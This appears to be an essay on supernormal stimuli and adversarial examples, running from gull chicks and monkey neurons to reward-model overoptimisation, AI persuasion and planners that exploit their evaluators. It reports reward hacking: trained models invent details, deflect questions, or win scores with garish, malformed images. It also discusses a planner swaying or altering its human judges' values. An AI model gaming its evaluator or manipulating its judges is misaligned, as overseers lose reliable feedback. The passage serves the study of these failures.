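Herring gull chicks peck at their parent's bill to get food. The bill is yellow with a red patch on its lower half. Tinbergen and Perdeck reported in 1950 that chicks peck faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at the bill. Biologists call such an object a *supernormal stimulus*. The pecking rate is like an evaluator's score, and food is like the true value. The rod gets a higher score than the bill but provides no food.

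Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod might look like the bill as a crouching chick first sees it from below. Later experiments gave little support to this idea and some support to another, that the rod appeals to the chicks' taste in food, since chicks also chose food items that were red, thin or marked with white stripes. The experiments couldn't rule out other explanations.

The response is graded, so an exaggerated stimulus might provoke a stronger one. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* found that differences in the size of the patch, even within the natural range, strongly affect how intensely chicks beg. Chicks don't normally encounter patches outside that range, so their response to them goes untested. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman tested several model bills on a related species. The ordinary model drew significantly more pecks than a rounded or very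 short one, but not significantly more than an extremely long, thin one.

Textbook accounts of the gull work are simpler than the original data, at least for colour. In Tinbergen's first results, black patches attracted more pecks than red ones, but his account became simpler and more clear-cut from one paper to the next. In an abstract that Machteld (2013) reprinted on a blog, Carel ten Cate of Leiden University relates these changes partly to expectancy bias, a researcher's tendency to find what he expects. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), and black again attracted more pecks. According to a news report reprinted in the photo journal *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, they then showed each colour equally often, which Tinbergen had not done, and the chicks tended to prefer red. Tinbergen was therefore probably right that chicks prefer red,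 although his own experiment didn't show it.

### Images evolved for a single neuron

Tinbergen had to guess which exaggerations to try, but Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used an automated search in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*. They recorded from electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing where neurons respond to complex things such as faces. An image generator turned lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures, starting with 40 pictures based on random grey textures. A monkey looked at each picture for a tenth of a second, and the neuron's firing rate was the picture's score. The search used these scores without any information about how the neuron was wired. It kept the ten best lists, made 30 new ones by mixing and randomly altering lists that had scored well, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds over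 one to three hours.

In 45 of 46 experiments, across six monkeys, the firing rate changed significantly as the pictures evolved. Ponce and colleagues also compared each site's strongest responses to evolved and natural pictures. These differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved picture produced the stronger response in 24 of them. In a separate comparison with 2,550 natural images, one site responded slightly more strongly to photographs of one of the monkeys' caretakers in a protective mask and gown than to its evolved pictures. Some evolved pictures looked a little like a monkey or a familiar person, and others fitted no obvious category.

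The highest of many noisy responses is partly due to luck, as in the optimiser's curse. For one neuron, the researchers therefore showed the evolved pictures again two days later, along with 2,550 natural images. The later generations still produced stronger responses than the early ones. A natural image outside the test set might have produced a stronger response than any they tried. They could check this more thoroughly on an artificial network, where most evolved pictures activated their target unit more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs.

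In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used an artificial network as a model of the monkey's visual system to design images that pushed chosen sites in V4, an intermediate visual area, beyond their naturally occurring activity. The method could also control the activity of groups of sites, though not perfectly.

These experiments show that some inputs excite real neurons more than the natural images researchers tried, but not that the monkey mistook those pictures for anything. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little in common, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A single neuron is therefore a poor stand-in for a concept, and the brain can compare its response with those of many others before the animal acts.

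### How small the change can be

Researchers measure a change to an image by squaring the change in each colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If the values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, while two typical photographs of the size used here differ by about 130.

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked for small changes to photographs that would alter the firing of 21 sites in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex. They fitted a network to the recorded responses, attacked the network to find such changes, and showed the monkey the original and altered photographs for 100 milliseconds each. They refitted the network to the new recordings and repeated the process over six days. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest changes grew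 2.7 times. Random noise and blending with another photograph had much weaker effects.

For 17 of the sites, they started with photographs from a category that evoked a weak response, such as dogs. On average, a change of about 4 was enough to raise the response to the level for the site's favourite category. A change of 10 raised it to 310 spikes per second, compared with an average of 216 for unaltered photographs from the favourite category. That average is easier to exceed than the response to the best single photograph, which Ponce and colleagues used for comparison. The altered dogs usually didn't look like members of the favourite category. In a separate test, people who saw two images in quick succession correctly judged whether a change of size 1 had been made 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

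Guo and colleagues then compared the neurons with units near the output of artificial networks, scaling each response by how much it normally varies between photographs. Units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the neurons, but units in networks trained on adversarial examples were slightly less sensitive. The comparison favours the neurons, because the researchers knew the networks' exact weights when designing attacks but had only an approximate model of the monkey's neurons.

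One reader of these results reasoned that the cortex has much the same structure throughout, so a person's concept of "good" is probably about as robust as a monkey's concept of a dog, and a machine could learn one at least as robust. The same reader still concluded that robust alignment is so hard that it doesn't even work on humans. Both conclusions assume that results from single sites in one monkey extend to abstract ideas in people. Guo and colleagues are unsure why vision seems so reliable if its neurons are so sensitive. The brain may correct the errors by combining many neurons, or recognition may be less robust than people had assumed.

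### Making people see another animal

To test recognition directly, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs of animals to change a network's answer. They then showed each image for 200 milliseconds to 119 people, who chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. They focused on changes of size 30 or less, a range in which random changes don't impair human recognition.

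Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the network had been trained on adversarial examples, a change of 30 led people to give a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending the photograph with one from the target category, within the same limit, had no effect. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on a brief glimpse. People typically needed a change about twice as large as the networks did to be disrupted equally.

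It is less clear that these people made a mistake. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a change of more than about 20 is enough to paste a small picture of another object into the scene, which can fool people without any model of their vision. Blending whole photographs doesn't test that simpler trick. Some of the effect appears with smaller changes, since the chosen category's advantage passed ten percentage points at about 9. But if a search has drawn convincing cat features over a dog, "cat" may be a reasonable description of the picture. The altered dogs in the monkey experiment are closer to adversarial superstimuli, because they excited the neurons without looking like what those neurons normally respond to most.

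The failure of ordinary networks to fool people also bears on an earlier dispute. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images with the network's label and one or more alternatives. In their first experiment, people chose the network's label 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also reported that in several experiments about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that counting participants hides how weak the agreement can be. In a version with 48 images and 48 labels, a person who agreed with the network twice counted as much as one who agreed every time. In new experiments, they produced images that people and networks classified completely differently.

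Firestone, who reviewed their paper for the journal eLife, replied that he and Zhou had only set out to refute a claim that such images were "totally unrecognizable" to people. Both sets of analyses support that refutation. The reviewers also asked whether two networks trained on different photographs would agree about each other's adversarial images. If they didn't, low agreement with people would be little evidence of how human vision differs from a network's. Agreement between people and networks is weak on average and depends heavily on the images chosen, so a designer can't assume that whatever fools an ordinary network will also fool a person, or that it won't.

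### Whether human values can have adversarial examples

Developers often rely on people to judge plans or to label the examples that train an evaluator. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, has argued that human values may have adversarial examples too, including arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. People have some protection because gut feeling and explicit reasoning can check each other, and we feel confused when they disagree. But both can err in the same direction, for example when someone wants a conclusion to be true, or one can be confident enough to override the other. Dai suggests that human persuaders got past this check in cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism, and he doubts it would survive a much stronger search.

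An alignment researcher who discussed this with him expected quick value judgements to go badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions. He trusted explicit reasoning more, since it has worked well in environments very different from the ones people evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on inputs very close to their training data. The difference is real, but most of the environments where explicit reasoning has worked were not selected to mislead anyone. Similarly, the network that told two spheres apart passed 20 million random tests before a search found its errors.

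Another reply is that values can't be wrong about themselves. A network that scores glass as a diamond is mistaken because the glass contains no carbon lattice, but if somebody sincerely prefers one future to another, there may be no further fact that the preference could get wrong. This reply limits the comparison with gulls. A chick's pecking exists to get food, whatever the chick enjoys, but a person who likes sweets isn't mistaken just because that taste evolved to guide people towards fruit.

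Approving a plan also involves beliefs about what the plan will do, and those can be false, as they are for the inspector of a siren world. Even when the facts are agreed, a person may approve a plan after hearing the arguments in one order and reject it after hearing them in another. At most one of those answers can reflect what the person valued beforehand. A defender of the reply could say that the conversation changed the person's values instead of misleading them, but then a planner can raise its score by changing its judges' values, and their approval no longer measures whether the plan is good by their original values.

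### What AI persuasion has shown so far

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far conversation can move human judgements. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In the first two experiments, the AI raised agreement by about 14 points on average compared with the control group.

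The AI's strongest human rivals were 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did paid research in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The researchers also tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and message length.

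| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when restricted. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

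One possible explanation is that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. It often is, but a persuader can also offer many weak arguments, much as a planner can produce glitter without diamonds. Hackenburg and colleagues can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that suits a particular person.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. In a follow-up a median of ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.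 A judge who waits before approving a plan may therefore be harder to sway, unless the planner can talk to the judge again just before the decision.

This is evidence that people are easy to influence in ways that have little to do with accuracy, but it falls short of a superstimulus. Political proposals have no agreed right answer, so changing one's mind about them isn't necessarily an error, and a shift of 14 points is moderate. The AI also followed a fixed strategy instead of searching for the most persuasive message. *Artificial Influence (2023)* describes a system that does search, by writing many candidate replies and sending whichever is most persuasive. It would need a model that predicts people's reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues released only a few example transcripts, partly because transcripts marked with their persuasive effect could help somebody train such a model.

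### Averaging over many judges

The images that Guo and colleagues made for one monkey's neurons might have little effect on another monkey's, although the researchers didn't test this. If human weaknesses are equally individual, designers could reduce their effect by averaging the ratings of many judges. Suppose each judge's error on a plan is the sum of a part that all judges share and a part that differs from judge to judge. Averaging over n judges divides the variance of the individual part by n but leaves the shared part unchanged.

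Let true value, the judges' shared error C and each judge's individual error I be independent, each with mean zero and variance 1, and let a planner choose the best of 1,000 plans. With one judge, the chosen plan has an expected true value of 1.87. With 100 judges, this rises to 2.29, and adding more makes almost no further difference. Without the shared error, going from one judge to 100 would raise the expected true value from 2.29 to 3.23, close to a perfect evaluator's 3.24.

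Averaging also reduces the effect of flaws that only one judge has. A plan that adds 20 to one judge's score adds only 0.2 to the average of 100 judges and hardly moves the median. A planner might overcome this by exploiting many judges' flaws in one input. If 100 image changes, each exploiting a different judge's flaw, have size 10 and are at right angles to each other, their sum has size 100, which is less than the distance between two typical photographs. Combining the changes might weaken the effect of each one, but a planner that can give each judge a separate input doesn't have to combine them.

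The experiments on people suggest that they share much of the weakness. Gaziv and colleagues designed their images without any data from the people who later viewed them, yet those viewers chose the planted category 60% of the time. If every image had that chance with each viewer independently, a majority of 100 viewers would choose the planted category about 97% of the time, so a majority vote would make the error more likely. The real figure depends on how the 60% varies across images and people, and Gaziv and colleagues leave open which weaknesses all humans share.

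The political results are averages over thousands of people. The AI's advantage over human persuaders held on all ten issues and was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. If every member of a large panel had the same kind of conversation beforehand, the panel's average would move by about as much as the participants' average did.

Judges of different kinds can catch more of each other's errors than judges of the same kind. A person would reject most images that fool only an ordinary network. But Gaziv and colleagues used a more robust network to design images that fooled both people and separately trained networks of that type, so a panel of people and robust networks could still agree on the wrong animal.

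## What happens when learned evaluators are optimised against

To find out when a reward model stops predicting people's judgements well, developers would have to collect those judgements throughout training, which is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using another network's judgements in place of people's.

### Gold and proxy scores

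The researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs to predict the labels. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers were really improving.

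They optimised either by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, or by reinforcement learning, and measured both by the KL divergence D from the original language model. For best-of-n sampling, D is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers. With d = √D, and with the original model's gold score set to 0, the gold score closely followed

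d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α determines how fast the gold score rises and β how soon it starts to fall. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2 (invented values), the peak would come at 6.25 nats, which is the best of about 1,400 answers. The curve would return to zero at 25 nats, or about 200 billion answers, so a developer who uses only best-of-n sampling may never see the whole curve. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

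Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the invented example, halving β would double the height of the peak and move it from 6.25 nats to 25. More labels also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is mildly reassuring about more capable searchers, but the comparison covers only two sizes.

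A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings. Training new proxies on new labels looks more promising. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a new proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula gives k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), which is βd log k higher than the single-round score.

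Independent, normally distributed noise could not make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues expect that most of the fall comes from extremal failures, which occur as the optimised answers drift away from the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for instance, the proxy might keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping. They didn't test this explanation or examine how the proxies represent quality, so the curves don't show whether a distorted internal concept caused the fall.

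The gold score also comes from a network, and the proxies share its architecture and learned only from its labels. An answer that fools both would count as a success, so the experiment may understate the problem. It also leaves out the errors people make when they choose an answer that merely looks right.

### Falls and plateaus in later work

Some newer methods train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well too. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that quality rises and then falls.

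Not every flawed evaluator produces that shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator that adds the same constant to every true score, which leaves the ranking correct. The paper also cites an analysis of best-of-n and similar methods in which true quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Sometimes true quality barely changes. In one case the paper describes, changing a model's prompt raised a measure of how well its explanations matched the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had picked up the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

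In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that the gold score levelled off. They compare the language model to a firm and the reward model to its regulator, and use the economic term *rent* for any gain in proxy score that isn't matched by a gain in gold score. Across three families of models, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was rent.

The average hides some very bad behaviour. The experiment used two kinds of proxy reward model, matched in accuracy, and neither checked facts. One kind favoured confident, specific answers, and the other favoured displays of diligence. On 97% to 100% of test questions, language models trained on the first kind invented details about things that don't exist. Those trained on the second kind deflected factual questions in 67% to 98% of cases. A developer who knew only the reward models' accuracy could not have predicted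 which habit would appear.

Wang and colleagues also simulated audits that penalise the language model for rent. When the expected penalty was the same, frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, and random audits were as efficient as targeted ones. In the constructed example of a planner with rare flawed plans, however, it was worth investigating the winners of searches. Targeting may have added so little in the simulated audits because an auditor of a trained model already sees only answers that training has selected.

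In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), true quality did fall during training against a *rubric*, a list of explicit criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps. By step 600, the rubric score had climbed to 72%, 44 points above the benchmark score, which means the benchmark score had fallen to about 28%. On science questions, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak. Spelling out the criteria therefore doesn't remove the problem, though these benchmarks differ from the training questions, and the paper finds the most damage in such cases.

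*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher proxy score strictly lowers true reward. By that definition, the rubric-trained models over-optimised but, on average, the rent-seeking ones did not. We cannot tell from the scores in either case whether the evaluator's internal concepts were at fault.

### The best and worst words

All these experiments search using a language model, which rarely writes anything very strange. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, searched without one. They took the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer (about 128,000 tokens for the models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma).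 This guaranteed that they found each model's highest-scoring single-token answer.

The published top-scoring answers are sensible. One small reward model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and another, from the same developer, to "freedom". Slightly lower in its ranking, the first model placed "sonder" above "HOPE". The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The word also scored highly as an answer to what the *worst* thing ever is, as did "depends" and "impossible", so part of its score seems to have little to do with the question.

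The bottom of each list also contains errors. The model that favoured love gave its lowest scores to violent words and slurs, while the one that favoured freedom gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data. A search would steer away from good answers that contain them, and nobody would notice this by inspecting the answers it selected.

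The researchers compared the models with people using data from a website where more than 12,000 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between a reward model and the visitors was 0.29, so they agreed on about 65% of pairs. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. The visitors' favourite, "Universe", had an average rank of 320 among the models. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. Some disagreement is expected, because the visitors aren't a representative sample and they saw pictures.

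An exhaustive search of longer answers is impossible, so they used a gradient-guided search on the small model that favoured "LOVE". For the same question, the search found "LIFE" with a full stop and the marks for bold type, which scored 9.4. "LOVE" had scored 4.6, and the twenty or so best single tokens were all within about 0.7 of each other, so punctuation and formatting added far more to the score than any choice of word. When allowed more tokens, the search produced ungrammatical strings. One high-scoring answer, about the worst thing ever, ended with "This famous response WINS!"

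Christian and colleagues call these strings linguistic "superstimuli". Most of them keep some recognisable part of a good answer and add things that a person would not value, so they resemble the face that Bladon and Bent obtained, with its layer of fine texture. A language model trained with a KL penalty would hardly ever write them. The researchers looked only at the reward models' outputs and did not train a language model on these scores, so the strings are evidence of what a freer search could find, not of what training does.

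### Images that score too well

When an image generator is optimised against a learned evaluator, anyone can see the effects in its images. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator called Janus-Pro against several evaluators. Training on HPS, a network that predicts which images people will prefer, produced striking, oversaturated colours, while measures of whether the image contained the right objects got worse. Shortly after 1,200 training steps, the other measures also began to collapse. Training on an object detector produced plain, less attractive scenes built around the requested objects.

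With every evaluator, the generator also produced malformed objects and bodies, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why the scores had not discouraged this, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were for the same prompt, and people had judged one well formed and the other malformed.

| Evaluator | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Malformed image scored higher |
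|---|---|---|---|
| HPS (human preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM (match to the prompt) | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS performed close to chance, and the object detector usually gave both images the same score. The malformed limbs therefore arise mostly because the evaluator fails to detect them. It neither rewards nor penalises them, so they can become more common as the generator is optimised for something else. The garish colours are closer to the gull chick's red rod, since they exaggerate a quality that people like in moderation.

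Training on HPS still raised the generator's score from 0.28 to 0.36 on a separate benchmark that weighs consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty. Adding an evaluator that Hong and colleagues had built from about 200 examples to detect malformed images raised the score to 0.38. The flaws kept the generator from improving as much as it could have, except in the collapse at the end of the HPS run, when quality fell.

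In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a much stronger generator, FLUX.2-dev, against a reward model with 27 billion parameters. The reward model had learned from about 5 million votes by users of the comparison site Arena. It had nine times as many parameters as the largest proxy in the 2022 text experiment, and over fifty times as many comparisons to learn from. When the generator was trained on this score alone, the score kept increasing, but actual quality soon levelled off and then got worse. The same happened with PickScore, an older, public preference model. The two settings are too different to say how much the extra scale helped, but it didn't prevent quality from falling.

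They also observed unrequested garbled text, and photographic realism even when the prompt requested a cartoon. They had a second network look for each known exploit. If it finds one, the image loses any positive score from the preference model. Passing the check adds nothing to the score, so training doesn't push the generator to optimise for the detector. This veto doesn't work on exploits that nobody has noticed. With the veto and separate scores for following the prompt, the trained generator gained 69 points on Arena's public leaderboard, which on the usual Elo scale means people would prefer its images to the original model's about 60% of the time.

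Other generators show similar symptoms. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting among the effects of optimising preference scores. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image that breaks specific instructions in the prompt but still scores highly on a newer version of HPS. The training method may also contribute to over-optimisation. According to *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a common training method for these generators limits how far each update can go, but a bias in the calculation stops the limit from working. Overconfident updates are then left unrestricted, and the generator over-optimises sooner. None of these experiments traces an exploit to the way the evaluator encodes "beautiful" or "preferred".

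### Step by step through a planner's search

A reward model judges an answer or picture that already exists. A planner's evaluator judges a prediction, so errors can come from two places. Write T(p) for the future that plan p would really bring about, and W(p) for the one that the world model predicts. The amount by which the planner overestimates the plan is

E(W(p)) − V(p) = [E(W(p)) − E(T(p))] + [E(T(p)) − V(p)].

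The first bracket is the world model's contribution, because it would be zero if the predicted future were the real one. The second is the evaluator's error about the real future. For example, the second bracket is large for a plan that actually fills a warehouse with glittering non-diamonds.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studies planners for simulated tasks such as moving through a maze or pushing an object into position.

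1. An image encoder turns the current view into a list of numbers, z₁, and a picture of the goal into another list, z_goal.
2. The planner starts with a random sequence of H actions.
3. The world model predicts z₂ from z₁ and the first action, then z₃ from z₂ and the second action, and so on up to z_(H+1).
4. The planner calculates the squared distance between z_(H+1) and z_goal, which serves as the score, with lower values being better.
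5. It works out how this distance would change with each action, and adjusts all the actions slightly to reduce it.
6. After many repetitions of steps 3 to 5, the agent carries out the first few actions, looks again and makes a new plan.

The fifth step is mathematically the same as an attack on an image classifier. Errors also build up in the third step, because each prediction starts from the previous one.

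An invented example shows how both kinds of error enter the plan. Suppose the score rises by 1 for each unit of real progress, by 2 for each unit of a movement that the world model mispredicts, and by 3 for each unit of something that the evaluator overrates. A gradient step changes the three in the proportions 1 to 2 to 3, so they add to the score in the proportions 1 to 4 to 9. Real progress accounts for only one fourteenth of the increase, but the planner receives only the total score and can't separate the three contributions.

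Agrawal and colleagues tested whether the predicted distance from the goal matched the real distance. They ran the planned actions in a simulator, encoded the final view and measured its distance from the goal. On 50 maze tasks that the world model had not seen, the gradient planner steadily reduced the predicted distance, but the real distance did not improve. They ran the same test on the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again near those. With this method, the predicted and real distances were almost the same.

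In the invented example, picking the best of many random plans would divide the gains in the same proportions as a gradient step, so the difference must come from something the example leaves out. Agrawal and colleagues had two hypotheses. Gradient steps might carry the plan into situations that the world model had not been trained on, or the predicted distance might have many false valleys in which the search gets stuck. They tested each hypothesis by retraining the world model. For the first, they ran the planner's own action sequences in the simulator and added the true outcomes to the training data. For the second, they shifted recorded situations and actions slightly, in whichever direction most increased the prediction error, and trained the model to still predict the recorded outcome. This adversarial training should smooth out the valleys.

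| Task | Gradient planner | After training on its own plans | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |

The figures are success rates. Adversarial training also reduced the gap between predicted and real distance, while training on the planner's own plans did not. This favours the second hypothesis, although the maze result is an awkward fit because success rose by 20 points while the gap remained. It also suggests that labelling whatever the last search found may not repair an evaluator, because a new search can find new errors of the same kind.

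Even the unimproved planner succeeded in most attempts at these three tasks, probably helped by observing again every few steps. The exploited errors stopped it from improving but did no further damage. The cross-entropy method performed well but took more than ten times as long. It also did worse than the gradient planner on the longest plans for moving a whole human body, a task with 48 numbers to choose at each step.

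These experiments provide little evidence about the second bracket. The same frozen encoder measures both distances, so its errors don't show up in the gap. The evaluator is also unusually safe. A squared distance can't be less than zero, and the goal scores zero. Another scene can tie with the goal if the encoder gives both the same numbers, but it can't beat it. Designers have this protection only when they already have a picture of what they want. They can't get a picture of a good future in advance, and even the diamond-maker should prefer a larger heap of diamonds to the one in its picture.

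### Designs that exist only on paper

The second bracket appears by itself in *offline design*, where engineers have measured results for a fixed set of past designs and cannot test new ones during the search. They train a network to predict the result from the design, then follow its gradient to a better design. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) describes the usual outcome. The search leaves the region of the past designs and reaches a design that the network rates highly but that performs badly in reality. The error lies in the learned evaluator, because the network rates designs directly, without a world model.

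The paper's remedy is to train the network not to overestimate designs near the data. It runs the gradient search during training and uses the designs that the search reaches to keep the network's estimates down. The optimiser then gains less by moving away from familiar designs. As with the evaluator made of small bumps, though to a lesser degree, an excellent new design may also receive too low a score. The method acts on the network's output, so it would work the same way whatever internal representation had caused the overestimation.

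### Rewarding a network's internal features

In the diamond example, the score is the activation of a concept inside the network. Until recently hardly anybody trained a system on a score like that, but a few papers from 2026 come close.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. Checking every claim with a stronger model and a web search is expensive, so they checked only a sample and trained *probes*, small networks that read a concept from another network's activations, to predict the verdicts. One pair of probes finds claims that are likely to be false. The language model then maintains, retracts or corrects each one, and another pair of probes scores how well a retraction or correction resolves the problem. The reward for reinforcement learning is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and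 for staying on topic.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of these 58 points, 10 came from the language model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from successful corrections, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original model achieved roughly half of this reduction with the same monitoring and in-text corrections but no reinforcement learning.

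True value therefore rose, so the language model can't have earned its reward mainly by fooling the probes. It may still have learned to fool them a little, or might have done so with longer training. The best result also used the probes to choose among 32 attempts at each correction, which adds only about 2.5 nats of divergence. In the 2022 text experiments, true quality also rose at first.

During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text, so the language model can't raise its reward by rearranging its own activations while writing the same words. It would have to find words that produce misleading activations in the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues argue that their probes are also too simple to learn many of the strange rules that a large reward model could pick up from limited data. That should help, but even a dot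 product can pick up interference from dozens of unrelated features, so simplicity doesn't rule out a superstimulus.

*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) presents a reward model for reasoning that uses *attention*, the pattern of which earlier tokens a network draws on as it processes each new one. The paper criticises ordinary reward models for giving the same reward to different ways of thinking when they produce indistinguishable text. Its own reward model can score them differently, but this means a model trained on that reward could in principle raise it by changing its attention without improving its reasoning. The paper reports good results on later training tasks, but the model may still have done some of this.

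The clearest example of a generator exploiting an internal reward comes from images. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) builds its reward model on the internal representations of a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator. Early in training, the reward rose together with PickScore, which the researchers had held out as a check. Later, PickScore stopped rising or even declined. The generator had started to add people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and to drift towards an anime style when the prompt specified no style. PickScore is a poor gold standard, given what happens to generators that train on it, but the unrequested people can be seen in the images themselves.

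The reward model gave higher scores to images with people in them, which explains the first habit. There are at least two possible reasons for this preference. The voters who supplied the training data may have liked such images more, in which case the model's concept of a good image reflected their taste accurately and the generator applied a real preference where it didn't belong. Or the directions for "person" and "good image" may overlap inside the network, so that adding a person raises the score through interference. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the voters favoured people in otherwise similar pictures, and by measuring the overlap directly.

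## Making the evaluator robust with adversarial methods

Researchers who discover that an evaluator overrates pictures with people in them can correct it with new labelled examples, but the next search may find a different flaw. *Adversarial training* repeats this search and correction throughout training. At each step, a search looks for inputs that the current network gets wrong, and the network then trains on those inputs with the correct labels.

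### Training against a strong attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of this training as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

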